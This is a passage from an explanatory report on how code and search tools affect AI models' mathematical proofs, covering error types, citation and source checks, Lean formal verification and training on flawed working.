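| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% | +1.9 | −10.3 |

On average, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.3%, but the reasoning became somewhat worse. The share of missing steps rose from 45.9% to 48.8%, and the average score for individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%.

Logic errors became more common in all seven models, and unsupported assumptions in six. Algebra and arithmetic errors fell in only four and rose slightly in the other three. GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These two also gained the most accuracy (19.3 and 12.5 points), but both did worse on the other two measures of reasoning.

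These measures are imperfect because a valid proof can take a different route and skip steps of the reference solution. The step scores are also hard to trust, since GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning scored far higher than GPT-5's. The researchers therefore read 70 solutions themselves, ten per model, chosen from those that looked most suspicious by these measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions is probably much lower.

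The option to run code may also have affected the models even when they didn't use it. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If GPT-5 had rejected every solution that used code and chosen evenly between the two versions on the other 83.6% of problems, it would have chosen the version with code access 41.8% of the time. The actual figure was 41.4%. Unless GPT-4.1-mini ran code much more often on the problems GPT-5 compared, something else must have contributed, such as chance or a change in the model's instructions. It is similarly unclear whether using search raised Davis's scores for o4-mini, which improved with search on although the model almost never cited a page.

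Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning tended to be worse in solutions with more tool calls. This may be partly because harder problems need more calls.

Two methods reduced GPT-4.1's overdependence on code. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints. GPT-5, acting as judge, then preferred GPT-4.1's solutions to those written without code in 52.7% of cases, up from 45.6%, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second trained the model on pairs of good and overly code-dependent solutions, which raised the preference rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

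### Whether search has the same effect

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues left out search because irrelevant or unreliable pages would have made the effect on reasoning harder to isolate. They warn that their findings may not apply to other tools.

The shift towards skipped reasoning probably does carry over to search. Suppose a web page states that n² + n + 41 gives prime numbers but omits the condition that n must be below 40. A model that relied on the page would reach the same false conclusion as one that tested 40 values with code, and neither would have attempted a proof, which could expose the mistake. Similarly, referees' reports from First Proof often described solutions that gave routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step with a citation or a phrase such as "standard arguments". But models can do this without searching, so the reports are only indirect evidence.

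Search seems much less likely to reduce arithmetic errors, because a search engine doesn't do the model's calculations. Feng and colleagues found that even Python reduced Aletheia's computational errors only marginally, probably because Gemini already made few of them.

The effect on final answers could also be worse with search, because a web page can be wrong. In the code experiment, most models gave more accurate answers as their reasoning got worse, but a model that relied on a false page instead of reasoning could get worse at both. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing search alone with code alone and grading the proofs as well as the answers.

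### Which errors are easiest to notice

In the table below, "observed" means someone has reported the error in a model that had the tool available, whether or not the tool caused it. "Inferred" means the entry is a prediction based on how the tool works. Deep Think had both search and code, so its errors don't show the effect of either tool alone.

| Error | Unaided models | Models with search | Models with code |
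|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Observed: the nonexistent knot paper | Observed: Deep Think's nonexistent papers; less common in Aletheia after training | Inferred: a calculation can't confirm that a paper exists |
| Misremembered formula | Observed: o3-mini-high | Inferred: less common if the model looks the formula up | Inferred: less common if the model tests the formula on numbers |
| Misquoted source | Inferred: likely when a model cites from memory | Observed: Galambos's paper | Inferred: about as common as in unaided models |
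| Wrong convention | Inferred: likely when a term has several meanings | Observed: Aletheia on the Erdős problems | Inferred: the code would use the wrong definition too |
| Skipped proof | Observed: o3-mini-high's unproved conjecture | Observed: Deep Think's extrapolated formula | Observed: more logic errors in all seven models |
| Arithmetic slip | Observed: models tested without Python | Inferred: about as common as in unaided models | Observed: less common in four of seven models |

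Invented papers are usually the easiest errors to detect, because looking up the title takes seconds and requires no mathematics. Arithmetic slips are also easy to find by repeating the calculation with software. A reader can often catch a misremembered formula by trying it on a small case, if it gives a number that can be checked another way.

Misquoted sources take more work to catch because the paper is real and often relevant. In Guth's case, a reader only had to open the paper and look for Proposition 9.1. But a reader could notice the missing "almost" in the solution about long-run distributions only by understanding both the theorem and why the proof needed something stronger. Ivanisvili concluded that he would have to check all of Deep Think's references by hand.

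Wrong conventions can be even harder to spot, because the source and the calculation may both be correct. They can also make a correct proof look wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this risk for an AI proof checker, using a First Proof problem about Lie groups, which are continuous groups of symmetries. Specialists on this kind of problem assume that the groups can be written as matrices, but some Lie groups can't. A checker that isn't given this assumption may report a flaw in a valid proof, so in one test the researchers stated the assumption in the text.

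A skipped proof can go unnoticed when the final answer is right. To find it, a reader has to check that every step is justified, and a citation at the crucial step can make it look proved when it isn't. Search may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to find, as misquoted papers replace invented ones.

Automatic checkers with web access still miss many errors that experts find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two checkers on solutions from First Proof's June batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. The better one found about 16 of them in a single run, and the other found about 13. Roughly a quarter of the errors each checker reported didn't match any the referees had found.

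## Checks that stop a bad source from deciding the answer

A model can first guard against bad sources by skipping searches that can't help. Once it has a source, it can check whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Developers can also train models to recover from mistakes already in their working.

### Before the search

Xie and colleagues, who found that search makes models worse at declining unanswerable questions, also tested four remedies that need no training. Three of them change the instructions: they tell the model that it may decline to answer, give it examples of declining, or have it first judge whether the question has an answer. The fourth adds artificial documents to the search library indicating that a question has no answer. These are the averages for six models with search:

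| Remedy | Correct on answerable questions | Appropriate on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The changes to the instructions lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. They also reduced the cost of each correct response, by about a quarter when the instructions only permitted the model to decline. The added documents helped much less, perhaps because they ranked low in the search results or because ordinary documents outnumbered them.

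The effects varied widely between models. Allowing Llama 3.3 70B to decline lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points. Giving examples of declining to o4-mini, the only reasoning model in this comparison, lowered its accuracy on those questions by one point and improved its responses to unanswerable questions by 10.6 points.

Half the questions in this test were unanswerable, which makes the remedies look better than they would on a typical mathematics benchmark. The examples of declining raised accuracy by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 1.8 points on answerable ones. At those rates, they would lower overall accuracy if fewer than 12% of the questions were unanswerable.

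A similar instruction could have the model judge whether a mathematical problem is self-contained before it searches. That might prevent a pointless search on Davis's remainder problem, but it could also lead to more errors from memory, like those Wu and colleagues found.

### How good a check has to be

Suppose the model alone is right 90% of the time and the source 80%, as in the earlier odds calculation, and their errors are independent. A check rejects 90% of wrong sources and 5% of right ones. The model uses the source's answer if the check accepts it, and its own answer otherwise. Over 100 problems, we would expect these results:

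| Source | Check | Problems | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 76 | 76 |
| Right | Rejects | 4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 18 | 16.2 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 95.8 |

Accuracy is 95.8%, compared with 80% for always trusting the source and 90% for always ignoring it. A perfect check would give only 98%, because the model and the source are both wrong on two of the problems.

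In this example, missing wrong sources lowers accuracy more than rejecting right ones, because the model can usually work out the right answer by itself. If the check rejected 20% of right sources instead of 5%, accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points. If it caught 75% of wrong sources instead of 90%, accuracy would fall by 2.7 points. With 5% of right sources rejected, the check has to catch at least 58% of wrong ones for the model to do better than it would by ignoring the source.

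A check helps less when the model is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. If the model alone were right 30% of the time, the same check would raise accuracy from 80% to just 82.6%. On a hard research question, searching again after rejecting a source would probably be better than relying on the model's own answer.

The check may also share the source's error. This could happen if it relies on a second page copied from the first, or if the model writes a test program using the page's mistaken definition. Suppose the check always accepts a wrong source when it shares the error, and still catches 90% of the other wrong sources:

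| Wrong sources whose error the check shares | Wrong sources caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95.8% |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Half | 45% | 87.7% |
| All | 0% | 79.6% |

If the check makes the same error as more than about 36% of wrong sources, the model would do better to ignore all sources. If it makes the same error as every wrong source, the result is slightly worse than having no check, because the check still rejects a few correct sources.

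The model's own answer can also contain the source's error, in which case rejecting the source doesn't help. In the earlier example where the model and the source make the same mistake on five of the 100 problems, accuracy falls to about 93% even if the check still catches 90% of wrong sources.

### Whether the source supports the claim

The simplest check is whether a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, whether a web archive ever saved the page. On 435 questions from many academic fields, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

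The tool helped only if the model acted on its results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano often proposed links again after the tool had flagged them, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A working link also doesn't show that the model reported the source's content correctly. For example, a version of Aletheia misquoted a real paper by Galambos, and a link to that paper would pass this test.

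An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a more thorough check. QED is an open-source system in which several AI agents plan, write and check proofs of research problems. The developers found that, without a dedicated citation check, "a high percentage" of the citations from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty, but they give no figure. The faults included invented theorem statements, wrong attributions, nonexistent web addresses, and real sources that didn't contain the claim.

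QED requires the agent writing the proof to state each cited theorem exactly, give its location in the source, and show that the problem meets its conditions. A separate verifier then checks five things for every citation:

1. The web address works.
2. The title and authors are correct.
3. The statement appears at the cited location.
4. The quoted statement matches the source word for word.
5. The proof applies the result correctly and meets all its conditions.

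These checks target several errors from the First Proof trials. Looking up the cited location should show that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrongly attributed a theorem to Guth's Proposition 9.1. Comparing the wording with the source should catch the missing "almost" in its solution about long-run distributions. The main run in Search-o1 can't make this comparison because it never receives the original page.

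But none of the five checks establishes that the source is right. If a page states Dirichlet's theorem without the common-factor condition, a model can quote the page exactly and satisfy every condition the page lists. The citation would pass, although the theorem as quoted is false.

An and colleagues tested QED on two probability problems with parts of the system removed. Without the required citation format, the system sometimes misstated a theorem so badly that the theorem no longer applied. Without the citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes. These cases show the kind of error each part can prevent, but two problems are too few to measure how often it does.

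The full verifier, which also checks the problem statement and the logic, accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs in one setup, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. Even if we treat the 17 as independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The developers don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so we can't calculate how often the verifier rejects correct proofs.

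The verifier receives the problem and the finished proof, but not the reasoning behind it, to keep it from repeating the prover's mistakes. In early versions, An and colleagues found that a model tended to miss subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate run. But GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 214 proofs, so a verifier isn't necessarily useless when it is the same model as the prover.

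A citation check also can't examine a claim that has no citation. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) studied eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. The study did not confirm that any of the 22 citations were invented, though six needed further checking. But each proof relied on an important claim without justification.

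One problem asked whether a certain random field and a shifted copy of it have the same events of probability zero. The correct answer is no. In one attempt, the model assumed that the field had the same events of probability zero as a simpler field, called this a "fundamental result", and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. Checking citations would not have exposed the false assumption.

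Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool to find such claims. It looks for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", then uses a language model to judge whether the claim is important and unsupported. All five claims it flagged were real problems, but it found problems in only four of the eight proofs. It missed cases without these phrases, such as a real theorem applied where its conditions didn't hold.

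### Deriving first and comparing afterwards

A model can try to derive the answer and record the result before it opens a source. The derivation is then less likely to repeat the source's error, and if the two answers differ, the problem needs a closer look.

In the worked example, the model and the source are both right on 72 of 100 problems. The check can't change the final answer when the two agree, so the model could limit the check to the other 28 problems at most and still reach 95.8% accuracy.

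Deriving an answer first could save a lot of work if the check is laborious, such as a formal proof, but the model still needs the check to settle disagreements between its answer and the source. Yang and colleagues found that models often calculated the correct value but still gave a tool's false result. Deriving first also doesn't help when the model can't solve the problem without a source.

### Testing small cases

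A short program can often disprove a claim that looks plausible on a web page. For example, a page might state Dirichlet's theorem without the condition that the starting number and the step share no factor greater than 1. To test that version, a program could choose the two numbers at random and look for primes in the resulting sequence. If the numbers share a factor greater than 1, the sequence contains at most one prime, so the program would fail to find a second.

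Two large integers chosen at random share a factor greater than 1 about 39% of the time (the exact limit is 1 − 6/π²). Testing one random pair would therefore expose the missing condition about 39% of the time, and testing five would expose it about 92% of the time.

Small cases are poor evidence that a claim is true. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40. Some claims about infinite objects can't be tested on small cases at all.

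The program must use the problem's definitions, not the page's. For example, "D8" has two meanings, and a program that used the page's meaning would just confirm the page's answer.

### Checking an argument step by step

When a source gives a proof, a model can check the steps as well as the result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a checker that rewrites a proof as blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument. A language model then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block depends on are correct.

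This makes some unjustified steps easier to notice. In one solution to the Olympiad problem that Deep Think got wrong, an early result was that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The checker caught the mistake by comparing the two statements.

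The closest available test of whether a checker can find errors in mathematical sources used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors in them. Even after eight runs, the checker missed roughly 40% of those errors. It also reported several other supposed errors per paper, some of which may have been real ones that the authors hadn't mentioned.

With a 60% catch rate and the other figures in the worked example unchanged, accuracy would be 90.4%, barely better than ignoring the source. If the check also rejected half of the right sources, accuracy would be 86.8%. These figures are only illustrations, because a paper can contain an error and still give the right answer to the problem. The checker in this test ran on GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger model would probably do better.

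### Proof assistants and misstated problems

A proof assistant such as Lean can provide much stronger evidence for a claim if the model can state and prove it in Lean's formal language. Barring a software bug, Lean would reject any proof of Dirichlet's theorem with its condition left out, because that version is false. To use the correct theorem, the model would have to prove that the condition holds. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false.

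Until recently, formal proof took too much work to be a practical check on most sources. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that mathematicians can now check their own papers in Lean with a subscription to a leading AI model.

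But Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and that statement may not match the original problem. If a web page lost the superscript formatting in Davis's remainder problem, for example, a model could give a correct Lean proof of the wrong remainder.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of an easily overlooked error in stating a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A direct translation might use Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and the statement would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

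If a misstatement makes a theorem false, Lean can still accept the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A misstatement that makes the theorem true but easier, as in Erdős problem 75, is more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof.

Formal code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One of these papers claimed to prove a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. A model that found the paper and took "with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would wrongly believe that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

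Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. In an AI-written library, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

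Separate checks covered the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that the 17-million-line proof established exactly that statement, and several programs then checked the proof.

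Using several proof checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a 2026 spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's own checker and in others. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all of them, especially if different people wrote them in different programming languages. But even if all the checkers agree, that doesn't show that the problem on a web page matches the original.

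### Training on flawed working

The checks so far apply while a model is solving a problem, but developers could also train models to notice and correct errors in the text they are continuing. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters.

Researchers trained a model on 500 competition problems by having it continue from working that sometimes contained one deliberate error. Some errors were in calculation, such as a wrong sign, and others were in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. The model earned a reward of 1 if it reached the correct final answer and −1 if it didn't. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same problems without the flawed working.

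In one test problem, the working gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. Trying a square would have exposed the mistake, because the false formula gives 360° instead of 90°.

The model trained on flawed working and the one trained only on normal problems both solved 41% of 100 normal test problems. When the working began with an error, the first solved 24% and the second solved 19%, while the original model, with neither kind of training, solved 20%. The researchers concluded that ordinary training had made the model less robust.

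The evidence for that conclusion is very weak, because 19% and 20% differ by one problem. The five-problem advantage from training on flawed working could also easily be chance. Even after that training, the model missed 76 of the 100 problems that began with an error.

The errors also appeared in what looked like the model's own working, so a model trained this way might learn to check its earlier steps but still accept a formula from a web page without checking it. To train for search, developers could put the errors in retrieved pages instead, mixed with correct pages so that the model doesn't just learn to ignore sources.
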